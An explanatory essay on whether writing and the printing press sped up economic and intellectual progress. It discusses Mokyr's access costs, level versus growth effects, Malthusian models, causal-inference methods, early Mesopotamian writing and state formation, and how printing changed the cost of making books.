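# Writing and the printing press as historical tests of how much a cognitive technology can speed up progress

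## What would it mean for writing or printing to speed up progress?

A cognitive technology is a tool or technique that helps people store, copy, find or process information. Scribes in Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, were writing on clay by about 3300 BCE. Johannes Gutenberg and his business partners began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The electric telegraph came into use in the 1830s and 1840s, and the electronic computer in the 1940s. The internet grew out of research networks of the 1970s and reached the general public in the 1990s. Each made some part of handling information much easier.

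Historians and economists have long disputed how much people gained from writing and printing. Part of the dispute is over whether knowledge and production grew faster after people adopted writing or printing than they otherwise would have, and if so, by how much and for how long. Answering that takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, because most of the evidence comes from centuries with hardly any statistics.

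### Storage, copying and the cost of finding things out

The anthropologist Jack Goody introduced the phrase "technology of the intellect" in 1977, with writing as his main example. He noticed that people in newly literate societies mostly use writing to make lists. A list of tribute received is a memory aid, while a to-do list is closer to a calculation, because the writer can reorder it, count the entries and cross some out. Stephen Levinson's *On Cognitive Artifacts* (2023) extends Goody's point to every external object that helps people compute (an abacus, a slide rule) or remember (a receipt, a knot in a handkerchief). Writing does both, though it seems to have started as a memory aid. Sumerians kept clay tokens that stood for a debt, say of five sheep, inside clay envelopes and marked the contents on the outside. Eventually the marks made the tokens unnecessary.

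Printing increased the number of copies of a page but added little to what each copy could do for its reader. A useful way to compare a press with a clay tablet or a computer network is therefore by how each changed access costs. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) uses this term in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* for the money and time a person spends to find and use knowledge that somebody else already has.

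Mokyr divides access costs into four parts. A dyer who wants a more colourfast red, for example, has to learn that a recipe exists, find out who has it and will share it most cheaply, get it by reading, travelling or paying an expert, and judge whether it is reliable. A printed book of recipes makes the recipe much easier to get, and a printed catalogue makes it easier to discover. Printing can make reliability easier or harder to judge, since it spreads bad recipes as easily as good ones.

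In Mokyr's account, access costs depend not only on technology but also on whether discoverers are willing to share, whether people use the same measures and terms, and whether there are markets and organisations through which knowledge can pass. Much eighteenth-century know-how was never written down, and travelling craftsmen carried it from workshop to workshop. Mokyr concludes that printing was not decisive "in and of itself", because otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. This argument rules out printing as a sufficient cause of modern growth, but printing may still have been a necessary cause, or one that acted slowly.

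Mokyr gives several ways that easier access to knowledge could raise output. Producers who lag behind can copy the best existing technique. Inventors can combine techniques they would otherwise never have heard of and avoid reinventing what others have already made. People who understand why a technique works can also fix problems with it and adapt it to new uses. The gains from copying end once every producer uses the best technique. Recombination may have no such limit, because each new technique adds to the stock that later inventors can draw on.

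### Two ways of going faster

That contrast reflects the difference between a level effect and a growth effect, which matters for every claim about a technology's effect. A level effect is a one-time gain that leaves output or knowledge higher but does not change its later growth rate. A growth effect is a lasting increase in the growth rate.

A hypothetical country has an income of 100 that grows 0.2 per cent a year. Mokyr uses this rate for the old world when he contrasts it with the modern one, where 1.5 per cent is more typical. Income takes about 350 years to double at 0.2 per cent and less than 50 at 1.5 per cent. The country could receive either a one-time gain of 20 per cent at the start or a doubling of its growth rate to 0.4 per cent.

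| | Income after 100 years | Income after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 0.2 per cent a year | 122 | 182 |
| The same growth, after a one-time gain of 20 per cent | 147 | 219 |
| Growth of 0.4 per cent a year | 149 | 331 |

A level effect and a growth effect differ greatly after three centuries, but by only two index points after one. Historians don't know any country's income in 1600 precisely enough to detect a difference that small.

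The two are even harder to tell apart with real technologies, because their gains arrive gradually. Mokyr stresses that new techniques have to spread between regions and trades, and that their promoters have to adapt them and win over sceptics, so total output does not jump. Suppose the 20 per cent gain arrives evenly over a hundred years. Growth then runs at about 0.38 per cent a year for that century and afterwards drops back to 0.2 per cent. An economist with data for that century alone would correctly report that growth had nearly doubled, but would be wrong to expect the pace to last.

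For a lasting effect on growth, people must keep finding new ideas at a higher rate. In economists' standard equation, the growth of ideas is research effort multiplied by research productivity, the rate at which people produce new ideas per unit of effort. Printing could have raised research productivity by making each scholar more effective, or research effort by making more people into scholars. Whether a one-time rise in either would lift growth permanently depends on whether ideas get harder to find as they accumulate.

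Studies in this field often report their results in log points, a unit of proportional change in which 0.20 is a rise of about 22 per cent. Successive gains in log points can be added, so two rises of 0.20 make 0.40, or about 49 per cent.

### Why better technology once meant more people

For most of history, income per person is a poor measure of economic progress, for a reason Thomas Malthus gave in 1798. When people earn more, more of their children survive, and as more people work the same land, each of them produces less. A better plough, or a better way of keeping records, therefore makes people richer for a while, but the population then grows until they are as poor as before. An economy in which population growth absorbs the gains in output, so that income per person barely rises, is called a Malthusian economy.

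Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set this out in a small model. Output per worker is

y = (AX / L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters. Parents spend a fixed fraction γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so each parent has γy/ρ surviving children. (Everyone in the model has a single parent.) The population stops changing when each parent has exactly one child, and that happens when y = ρ/γ. Technology does not appear in that expression at all. It appears in the number of people per unit of land, which settles at (γ/ρ)^(1/α) × A and so rises one for one with A.

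If α is one half and technology improves by 20 per cent, income per worker first rises by about 9.5 per cent. Parents then raise more children, and after three generations the population is 17 per cent larger while income is only about 1 per cent above its old level. Eventually the population is 20 per cent larger and income is back where it started. If writing greatly improved technology in a Malthusian economy, the gain would therefore appear in the number of people and the size of towns, and hardly at all in average income in a later century.

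Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Countries with better technology had denser populations, as predicted. The effect on income per person was about a tenth as large as the effect on density and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data behind such tests are weak. Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, traces the population figures in this literature, including those Ashraf and Galor use, mostly to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Jones. For most countries before 1500, the atlas figures are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900 because they had nothing better to go on. They also often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had and the number of people that economy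 could feed. A researcher who then uses population as evidence about the economy is relying on their opinions about the economy. Part of the pattern that Ashraf and Galor found could have arisen this way, since anyone who assumes that advanced societies were densely populated will give them high population figures.

England has much better records, and they suggest that the Malthusian mechanism was real but slow. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. At that speed, people could enjoy the income from an invention for several generations before population growth eroded it. A productivity gain made in 1500 would therefore have shown up by 1600 partly as higher wages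 and partly as a larger population, so measuring either alone would understate the gain.

### What there is to measure

Income per person has provided little evidence of printing's effect on progress. Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information technology and economic change*, notes that economists have found no macroeconomic evidence of the press's impact. Elsewhere he compares this to Robert Solow's puzzle about computers, which had no visible effect on national productivity figures until the mid-1990s. National income figures from before 1800 are also reconstructions. In the best-known set, by Angus Maddison, the population totals for many countries before 1500 are copied from a 1978 atlas.

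City size is better documented than the population of whole countries, and Dittmar gives reasons to think it suits the question. Printers worked in towns and sold to townspeople, and where growth was spread across many cities, the wider economy usually grew too. But most people lived in the countryside, and city populations don't measure changes in how they lived. Cities also grew largely because people moved there from elsewhere.

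Productivity, the output that people obtain from given amounts of labour, capital and land, comes closest to what "better technology" means. Nobody recorded it, so economists have to infer it. Bouscasse and colleagues do so for England from two of the better-recorded series, real wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450 plague cut the English population by half, and real wages rose steeply. Over the next century and a half the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 England was back at almost exactly the combination of wages and population that it had had in 1300. Had productivity risen in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which the old relation between them did not allow. Formally, the method rests on the equation

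w = φ − αl + a

in which w, l and a are the logarithms of wages, labour and productivity and φ is a constant. Once the slope α is known, each decade's wage and population figures give that decade's productivity.

By this estimate, English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent per decade between 1810 and 1860. The method assumes that wages equalled what an additional worker added to output, a strong assumption for the Middle Ages. Gregory Clark's earlier series, derived from wages, rents and the return on capital, shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Since two serious estimates for the best-documented country in Europe differ by a factor of nearly two, a contribution of a few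 per cent from printing is too small to detect in national data.

Productivity is also a residual, the output left over after accounting for labour, land and capital. It therefore includes the effects of Henry VIII's sale of monastic land as well as any improvement in techniques. Bouscasse and colleagues list movable type and the spread of literacy as plausible causes of the turn around 1600, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. A single national series is not enough to separate these possible causes.

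One can instead measure knowledge directly by counting scientists, publications or discoveries. Printing distorts all of these counts because it changed what survives. A scholar whose work was printed is much more likely to appear in a modern biographical dictionary than one who wrote letters, so a rise in the number of known scientists after 1450 reflects both more scientists and better records of them. Counts of publications include reprints and nonsense, and they miss the craft knowledge that Mokyr's travelling artisans had but did not write down. Counts of discoveries depend on what a later compiler judged worth including.

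Averages can also mislead, because a few thousand highly trained people, such as scholars, engineers and instrument makers, might matter a great deal to invention while hardly changing a national literacy rate. Economists call the skills of this group upper-tail human capital. Early writing poses a different problem. Its first large effect may have been on state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer, build and coerce, and a government can collect more grain without increasing harvests.

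### Telling cause from coincidence

Even if perfect measurements showed that towns with printing presses grew faster, the growth might have attracted the presses, since printers had a commercial reason to set up where customers were rich and getting richer. To measure the effect of the press, we would need to know how the same towns would have fared without one. Economists call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, but economists have two standard ways of approximating it.

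Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that adopted something with the change in places that did not. Suppose two towns, Northford and Southford, each have 10,000 people in 1500, and a printer settles only in Northford. By 1600 Northford has 14,000 people and Southford has 12,000. Northford grew by 40 per cent and Southford by 20, so the estimated effect of the press is 20 percentage points. This estimate assumes that without the press Northford would have grown at the same rate as Southford. An economist can check whether this is plausible by comparing the towns' growth in the previous century. If Northford was already outgrowing Southford by 20 points between 1400 and 1500, the gap after 1500 is not evidence that the press increased growth.

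Towns with equal pasts might still have grown differently without a press, however. A printer might have picked Northford because a new trade route was about to open. Researchers can address this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Suppose that only the craftsmen of one town know how to cast type, and that they dislike travelling. Of a hundred towns nearby, 60 get a press; of a hundred towns far away, 20 do. Over the next century, the nearby towns grow by 28 per cent on average and the distant ones by 20. If distance from the type-casters affects growth only through the presses, the 8 extra points must come from the 40 extra presses per hundred towns, so a press adds 8 divided by 0.4, or 20 points, to a town's growth.

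This estimate is correct only if being nearby affects a town's growth through printing alone. If the nearby towns also lie on a better river that adds 2 points to their growth, dividing by 0.4 turns those 2 points into 5, and the estimate is 20 when the true effect is 15. Any small effect that an instrument has through another route is magnified in the same way, so the quality of such a study depends on how well other routes can be ruled out.

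Dittmar used distance from Mainz as his instrument for early adoption of printing, reasoning that the making of type was a trade secret among Gutenberg's associates and their apprentices. He estimated that early printing cities grew about 60 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600. Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that were native to a region in prehistory. Those species influenced when farming began, which in turn influenced the level of technology thousands of years later. It is hard to think of another way they could have affected population density in 1500, though there may be one.

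In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control gives a treatment to some of them and not others, much as a trial would. Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348 in a closely related way. The plague cut the supply of labour for reasons that had nothing to do with wages, so they use it to estimate how strongly wages responded to the number of workers. Their productivity figures depend on this slope, α.

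Even a flawless comparison between places can't show whether a technology sped up progress as a whole or only moved growth from one place to another. Suppose Northford and Southford would each have reached 13,000 people without the press, but the press drew a thousand migrants from Southford to Northford. The comparison still shows a 20-point advantage for Northford, even though the two towns together have 26,000 people either way. The data for the two towns would look the same if the press had created the whole difference. The comparison can also understate the effect of the press. If Southford's merchants bought Northford's books and prospered from them, Southford gained from the press too.

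### How much a small industry can add

The case that printing sped up progress rests heavily on spillovers, the benefits to people who neither pay for a technology nor use it, because a small industry can directly contribute only a little to overall growth. In growth accounting, a sector's contribution to overall productivity growth is roughly its share of spending times its own productivity growth. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of their income on books and printers get 3 per cent more productive every year. Buyers can then get the same books for less, which frees another 0.03 per cent of their income each year. After a century of this, an exceptional record for any industry, the whole economy is about 3 per cent more productive.

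The share of spending that goes to books can change. If books get so cheap that people spend more on them in total, the contribution grows over time, and if people spend the savings on other things, it shrinks. The more serious limitation is that the rule values a book at the price its buyer paid. European printers published many arithmetic textbooks that taught young men to work out exchange rates, profit shares and interest, and Dittmar argues that skills of this kind made whole cities more productive. A merchant's partners and customers benefit from his better arithmetic without having bought the textbook, and an inventor can get an idea from a borrowed manual without paying the printer. To turn the 3 per cent in the example into a gain of 20 per cent, these unpaid benefits would have to make up about five-sixths of the total.

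## What did writing change, and how quickly?

Writing began as bookkeeping and was used for little else for several centuries. Its first effects are therefore most likely to appear in the institutions that kept the accounts. Gains in knowledge came much later, and gains in ordinary people's living standards are the hardest to find.

### From tokens to tablets

Officials in Mesopotamia kept accounts long before anyone wrote. Their clay tokens and marked envelopes led first to an intermediate stage, which *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan) calls proto-writing, and then to writing. Shortly before 3300 BCE, officials were sealing the envelopes by rolling a carved stone cylinder over the clay. Once they no longer needed the tokens, they flattened the empty envelope into a tablet and added a sign for the commodity beside the number. Each of these tablets recorded one fact,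 such as an amount of grain.

Around 3300 BCE, scribes at Uruk began to record several transactions on a single tablet and to list people as well as goods. Benati and colleagues call this "true writing", but the early script, proto-cuneiform, did not yet fully encode a language, according to an article in the science magazine Scienceline on research that traces some of its signs to the images on cylinder seals. Scribes could use it to record who had received how much barley, but not to write down a speech.

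The Uruk texts from the earliest period number between 3,000 and 5,000, and nearly all are administrative. The rest are mostly lexical lists, or standard lists of words. Besides recording receipts, scribes calculated future debts and standard obligations and projected how herds would grow. They also counted dependent labourers by sex and age, using the same methods as for domestic animals. One specialist estimates that the farming recorded in the accounts of the next period, which ended about 2900 BCE, was ten times as large as in the first.

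The new technique moved slowly outside the southern plain, and more slowly still outside government.

| Who was writing in Mesopotamia | Date | Years after the first tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Temple administrators at Uruk | about 3300 BCE | 0 |
| Administrators in other southern cities, such as Ur and Umma | 3100 to 2900 BCE | 200 to 400 |
| Rulers of northern cities along the Euphrates | after 2600 BCE | about 700 |
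| Merchants and others outside the elite, with private archives | after 2000 BCE | about 1,300 |

Scribes trained for years, probably at the palace's expense, and few other people could read. For more than a thousand years, written knowledge became easier to access for administrators and almost nobody else. Printing, by comparison, was a commercial business from the start.

Maiocchi (2025), in *A Critical Examination of the Current Paradigms on the Origin of Writing*, argues that scholars tend to place the birth of writing in whichever region they study, and that the prestige of writing in modern societies has led historians to overrate it as a marker of ancient civilisation. Some large states never developed a script, including the Inka empire in the Andes and the Asante kingdom in what is now Ghana. Mesopotamia had large towns, seals and central storehouses before it had tablets.

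Inka officials did keep records, using knotted cords called quipu. *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, by Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, counts knotted cords as a writing system, along with clay tablets and inscribed turtle shells. By that definition, the Inka are not an exception. Their case shows that a large state can manage without script, but it leaves open whether one can manage without any durable records.

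### Temples, offices and walls

Even if states could form without writing, writing may have made them more capable. Benati and colleagues believe they are the first to test this with data from the period when writing appeared. They coded 32 polities (politically independent communities, here mostly towns with their surroundings) in Mesopotamia and western Iran at fifty-year intervals from 3500 to 2900 BCE.

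No tax records survive from 3200 BCE, so the study measures state capacity from archaeological finds. It uses government buildings, meaning large buildings with traces of administrative or communal activity, as a measure of the ability to raise resources and organise work. For bureaucracy, it uses seals that show scenes of authority or administration, along with images of a "priest-king", a bearded figure in a net skirt and a shepherd's cap, which it takes as a sign that the hierarchy had a top layer. Fortifications and metal weapons are its measures of coercion.

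The method is a form of difference-in-differences that also holds temperature, rainfall and the earlier arrival of proto-writing constant. Sites that adopted writing later had more and larger government buildings, and their seals and statues were more likely to show officials and priest-kings. Walls and weapons were associated with proto-writing rather than writing, so the coercive side of these states seems to have developed earlier. The results hardly changed when effects were measured fifty years after adoption, to allow for the time needed to construct large buildings.

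Uruk was by far the largest town when its scribes invented writing. Among the other towns, Benati and colleagues found that religious rule predicted adoption, but size and nearness to Uruk did not. In the south, temple households ran much of the economy with staff who were not related to one another, while leaders in the north relied on their kin. Benati and colleagues argue that a large organisation of unrelated people needs formal records, whereas a clan can enforce obligations through personal ties.

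This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the main result. Controlling for religious rule removes the effect of writing on every measure except the seals. The paper suggests that religious rulers adopted writing, which then strengthened the state. It is just as possible that temples built monuments and employed administrators for their own reasons, and that writing came along with the administrators. The government buildings of the south were largely temple compounds (the one at Uruk covered nine hectares), so "ruled by priests" and "has large public buildings" are nearly the same measure.

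Even without writing, the towns that adopted it would probably have developed differently from those that did not. Northern towns depended on rain, and many of them shrank or collapsed after about 3200 BCE, when a long dry spell was at its worst. Southern towns had irrigation and kept growing. A method that subtracts only the changes common to all sites will count part of that gap as an effect of writing. The study reports that climate variables explain little, though its measure of drought is a borderline predictor of adoption.

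The study acknowledges that archaeological evidence of this kind cannot cleanly test cause and effect. Its sample is also small and consists of long-occupied, well-excavated sites, though there are plans to extend it to about 70. For now, the study gives good evidence that writing, big buildings and layered administration arrived together, but only weak evidence that writing produced the other two.

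### States, taxes and the order of events

In a 2021 chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, David Stasavage used a standard worldwide sample of 186 cultures described by ethnographers. By Benati and colleagues' account, he found that writing had a significant effect on whether a society formed a state, about as large as the effect of having land suited to cereals. Writing had this effect by making bureaucrats and formal tax collection more likely. Benati and colleagues object that most of these cultures were observed between 1800 and 1950 CE, five thousand years after Uruk.

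*State History and Economic Development* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2014) scores the territories of 159 present-day countries for each half-century of the past 5,500 years. The scores are based on whether a territory had a government above the tribal level, whether that government was local or foreign, and how much of the territory it ruled. The paper reports a very close relationship between the formation of states and the adoption of writing.

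Some of that closeness may come from how they dated states. For Syria, for example, they relied on the clay tablets of Ebla, which document a kingdom there between 2600 and 2500 BCE. Where no such records survive, they looked for palaces, temples and large settlements. A state that wrote is easier to detect than one that didn't, so states and writing would seem to arrive together to some degree even if neither affected the other. They date the first state, at Uruk, to about 3500 BCE, some two centuries before the first tablets.

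Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, examine the order in which traits such as writing and the state appeared. Related cultures often share a trait because both inherited it, so counting them as separate cases exaggerates the evidence. Opie and Atkinson therefore placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how traits changed along its branches to produce the cultures that ethnographers later described. For each pair of traits, the model estimates how readily one appears when the other is already present and when it is absent. If writing appears more readily on branches that already have a state, then states probably encouraged writing.

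Data on writing and taxes cover only some of the 186 standard cultures. Among those with data on writing, 21 of 27 states had it, compared with 16 of 147 societies without a state. The estimated rate of adopting writing was 0.15 in states and 0.01 in other societies. The estimated rate of becoming a state was 0.17 for societies with writing and 0.02 for those without. Only the relative size of these rates matters. States and writing seem to have encouraged each other, and in the model, states showed no tendency to lose writing.

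In this model, taxes came before writing. Twelve of the 30 societies that levied taxes had writing, compared with 5 of the 53 that levied none. The estimated rate of adopting writing was 0.06 with taxation and zero without it. Grain, in turn, seems to have come before taxes. Cereals ripen at a predictable time, grow above ground and keep well, so a tax collector can find, assess and store them. The contents of the Uruk accounts fit this sequence, in which people grew grain, rulers taxed it and scribes recorded the tax.

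The support for each step varies. Opie and Atkinson measure it with a Bayes factor, which compares a model in which two traits influence each other with one in which they change independently. On their logarithmic scale, a score above 10 is very strong support. Writing and states score 48.4, and writing and taxes 19.9. Grain and taxes score only 3.4, or 1.4 in a version that allows some language families to have had grain at their root.

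The model's estimate that societies without taxes adopt writing at a rate of zero is also questionable. Five societies in the sample had writing but no taxes, and the model can account for them only by supposing that they once levied taxes and later stopped. A simpler explanation is that they borrowed writing from traders, missionaries or neighbours, as most societies with writing did. The paper acknowledges that its model does not explicitly include borrowing, but cites simulations in which the method copes with realistic amounts of it. Its evidence is better suited to explaining why societies keep and use writing than why people in Uruk invented it.

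### Did growing states need better records?

A more ambitious claim is that poor record-keeping limits how large a society can grow, and that writing lifts that limit. If so, writing would have done far more than help officials keep track of livestock.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, tested the idea on Seshat, a databank in which researchers code the features of past societies century by century. Their version had 414 data points from 285 polities in 30 regions, from Neolithic villages to empires. Peter Turchin and colleagues had already condensed 51 variables into nine. Four measure scale (population, territory, the capital's population and levels of hierarchy), and the other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

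The authors used principal component analysis to see how the nine move together. If you measured the height and weight of a thousand people, the two would mostly rise together, so a single score for overall size would capture most of the differences among them. A second score, independent of the first, would capture what is left, which is whether a person is heavy or light for their height. The first component is the score that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of the remainder.

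In the Seshat data, the first principal component accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. All nine measures contribute strongly to it, so it amounts to a score for general size and complexity. The second accounts for 6 per cent. Writing, money and texts raise it, while territory, population and the size of the capital lower it, so it measures how advanced a society's information systems are for its size.

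Shin and colleagues then found that, as the first score rose, the average second score fell until the first reached about −2.5, climbed until about −0.5, and then fell again. In their interpretation, societies at first grow mainly in size. At −2.5, which they call the Scale Threshold, further growth becomes difficult without better records and means of exchange, and those improve rapidly. At −0.5, the Information Threshold, records are good enough for societies to grow quickly in size again.

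Kohler and colleagues report that polities near the first threshold had a median population of about 23,000, and those near the second about 87,000. Iceland was close to the first threshold around 1000 CE. It had an elected official who declared the law, and no written laws for another century. Kohler and colleagues think a society has to reach a certain size before writing is worthwhile, because scribes need schools and archives, which are expensive.

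The pattern is intriguing, but it is not strong evidence that writing removed a limit, because it lies in a component that accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation. Shin and colleagues answer that a small component can still reflect a real relationship. Their example is a set of points along a sine wave, where the first component accounts for 98 per cent of the variation yet misses the wave completely. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the pattern could matter, and they say that their main results come from inspecting the plots by eye.

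The final downturn could also come from the way Seshat codes societies. Its variables were chosen with pre-modern societies in mind, and once a society has a script, a literature and coins, there may be little left to score, while its population and territory can keep growing. The second component would then fall past a certain point even if writing had no influence on growth. Shin and colleagues accept that this saturation might explain why large societies end up looking so similar. Their simulations suggest that it does not explain why so many polities cluster at the upper end of the first component. If it did, they argue, the cluster would sit right at the maximum, and it doesn't. That test concerns only the cluster's position, so the coding could still explain the downturn.

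Polities in the data also fall into two clusters along the first component, which other researchers have sometimes taken for two stable forms of society. Shin and colleagues trace this clustering largely to an artefact of the data, since records for different regions begin at different dates and at different levels of development. Their finding shows how easily a databank of this kind can produce a historical pattern by accident.

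The Americas also pose a problem for the theory. Most of the American societies in the sample stayed below the Scale Threshold and never developed writing, which the authors attribute partly to the lack of animals that could carry riders or heavy loads. But the Inka heartland around Cuzco passed both thresholds in the fifteenth century with a second score of about −2.3, far below anything in the averages. The Inka became large while their writing, texts and money remained rudimentary by Seshat's measures. One exception does not refute a general tendency for growth to depend on these tools, but it is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on growth without them.

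### What people could know

Writing's effect on knowledge is a separate question from its effect on bureaucracies. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued that writing allowed clerks with leisure to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. Astronomy is the best example because it shows exactly what a written record adds.

Babylonian scholars regularly recorded the positions of the moon and planets, the weather, the level of the river and the price of barley. The surviving tablets, known as the astronomical diaries, run from the seventh century BCE to the first. From records like these, astronomers learned that eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. They also estimated the average length of a lunar month to within a second, and Greek astronomers adopted their figure.

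Astronomers with centuries of written eclipse records could measure the length of the month far more precisely than anyone could by watching the sky for a few years. A lunar eclipse marks the moment of full moon, but an observer without a good clock might misjudge that moment by an hour. If he measures a single month, his result could be off by an hour. If he uses two eclipses three hundred years apart, the same error is spread over about 3,700 months and comes to about one second a month. The moon's uneven speed complicates this, but the principle holds. An oral tradition would struggle to preserve the exact date and hour of an eclipse for three centuries.

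This gain in knowledge came from storage alone, and it was very slow. The earliest surviving diaries date from more than 2,500 years after the first tablets, and the scholars who kept them could record the moon's movements only as they happened. The knowledge did not obviously make anyone more productive, as its main uses were the calendar and the reading of omens.

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that people in a society without writing unconsciously adjust the past to suit the present. Their best-known example comes from Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. When British officials first wrote down its traditions, the founder had one son for each division of the kingdom. Decades later, some of the divisions had disappeared, and so had the corresponding sons in the version people then told. The people telling it weren't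 lying, but they had no written record to check it against.

When statements are written down, a later reader can see where they conflict. Goody and Watt believed that this made people more critical and helped the Greeks separate history from myth and develop formal logic. They stressed the alphabet, which is far easier to learn than cuneiform and so allowed many more people to read.

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole published the best-known test of such ideas, *The Psychology of Literacy*, in 1981. They worked among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it from friends and relatives, outside school. This let the researchers separate the effect of literacy from the effect of schooling, which in most countries come together. Vai people who could read and write the script did better at particular tasks that resembled their uses of writing, such as giving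 clear instructions, as in a letter, but not at abstract reasoning in general. People who had been to school were better at explaining their reasoning.

That result counts against the strong version of the thesis, in which learning to read changes how a person thinks in general. It counts less against a weaker version, in which a society changes because it keeps texts that somebody can compare. The Vai used their script mostly for letters and personal records, so they had no large body of old arguments to criticise. Other critics point out that Greek citizens argued constantly in assemblies and courts, which could have taught them to demand proof even without an alphabet. Because Greece is a single case, no comparison can tell these explanations apart.

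If schools and institutions cause most of the changes associated with writing, the invention of writing does not by itself determine when those changes begin. Mesopotamia had scribes for well over two thousand years before the Greeks had an alphabet, and what those scribes produced depended on who taught them and what their teachers wanted recorded.

### Did people live better, or grow more numerous?

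The evidence on living standards suggests that a few people gained. *The dawn of inequality* (2026), a working paper on southern Iraq, finds that grave goods there were fairly equal before the late fourth millennium BCE. From then on, and especially in the third millennium, some people were buried with great wealth, most famously in the royal cemetery at Ur, where graves held golden objects and human sacrifices. The change began at about the same time as writing. Irrigation, trade and states were also developing then, so the timing doesn't show that writing was the cause. But growing inequality fits the early tablets, in which officials kept track of other people's labour and grain.

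In a Malthusian economy, better technology eventually produces a larger population rather than a lasting rise in average income, so the question is whether population grew faster after about 3000 BCE than before.

Towns around Uruk, in the southern plain, grew quickly, but writing can't have started that growth. They began to expand after 3700 BCE, some four centuries before the first tablets, as a drier climate turned marsh into farmland. Many of the new townspeople had moved in from the countryside and from as far away as Iran, and the towns of the north emptied, so counting only the south would mistake migration for overall population growth.

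The usual estimates show world population growing at much the same slow pace in the thousand years before 3000 BCE as in the thousand years after. This could mean that writing made no difference to growth, but the estimates could not have revealed a difference if there was one. Guinnane's objections to the population figures for 1500 CE and earlier apply even more strongly to those for 3000 BCE. Models of accelerating long-run growth that start from the same figures have the same weakness.

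Even with a perfect census, writing's effect on world population would be hard to see. Suppose that world population was growing at 0.05 per cent a year, that a tenth of humanity lived where officials used writing, and that writing doubled the growth rate there, which would be an enormous effect. After a thousand years, those regions would have 65 per cent more people than without writing, but the world would have only about 6 per cent more, because growth elsewhere had not changed. Estimates of the population in 2000 BCE are far too inaccurate to reveal a difference that small.

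Borcan and colleagues treat the presence of a state as a rough indicator of development, which gives another way to look for a change of pace. Their world index rises fast from 3500 to 2300 BCE and then stagnates for a long time, with rapid growth returning only after 850 BCE. Taken at face value, this burst and plateau look more like a level effect than a growth effect. But the boom begins before writing, and because the index is on a logarithmic scale, a few new states produce a boom when hardly any exist. Going from one state to four counts for as much as going from 40 to 160.

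Later evidence from Borcan and colleagues is more informative. They find that by 1500 CE population density and urbanisation were highest in places with an intermediate length of state history, and lower in those with the longest. Iraq, Egypt and China, where states are oldest, are poorer today than Denmark or Japan. If early writing and early states had raised growth permanently, the places that had them longest should have pulled ahead, because even an extra 0.01 per cent a year makes a population 65 per cent larger after five thousand years.

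That is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that writing permanently raised growth in the places that adopted it early. Late adopters received writing fully developed, along with whatever the older societies had learned. If the benefits spread as easily as writing itself, a comparison of countries would show little advantage from an early start, even if humanity as a whole had gained a great deal.

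## How much cheaper and more plentiful did printing make books?

For more than 4,700 years after the first tablets, a second copy of a text usually took as much writing as the first. Woodblock printing, used in East Asia from the Tang dynasty and in Europe by the fourteenth century, was an exception, but a carver had to cut a new block for each page, which could print only that page. A printer with metal type could take apart a page of type and reuse the letters for the next one.

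### Scribes, type and paper

In a preliminary draft of *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) puts the labour of writing at about two-thirds of the cost of a typical manuscript. A scribe could work faster for less money, but his handwriting became harder to read. Some scribes had price lists for the different styles of handwriting they offered. Universities sped up copying with the pecia system, in which several copyists worked at once from separate sections of a master text, but someone still had to write every page of every copy.

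A printer spent most of his money before he had anything to sell. According to Dittmar's 2011 article on the press, a full set of equipment cost a printer who could not make his own type four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. He then had to buy paper for the whole edition and pay workmen to set the text letter by letter. He recovered the money only as the copies sold, so most printers needed a financial backer.

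Suppose a scribe's copy of a book costs 30 days' wages, 20 for the writing and 10 for paper and binding. Setting the same book in type costs 200 days' wages, and each printed copy then costs 10 for paper and binding plus 1 for work at the press. In an edition of n copies, the average copy costs 200/n + 11 days' wages.

| Copies printed | Cost per copy, in days' wages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 211 |
| 10 | 31 |
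| 100 | 13 |
| 500 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 |

The printer's cost per copy falls below the scribe's from the eleventh copy. By the hundredth, the printer has made most of the possible saving, and after that nearly all of the cost is paper and binding. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites an estimate that the labour cost of a copy fell by a factor of 341. But if labour was two-thirds of the cost before printing, even that saving could cut the price by only about two-thirds. For books to get cheaper still, printers had to use less paper or pay less for it.

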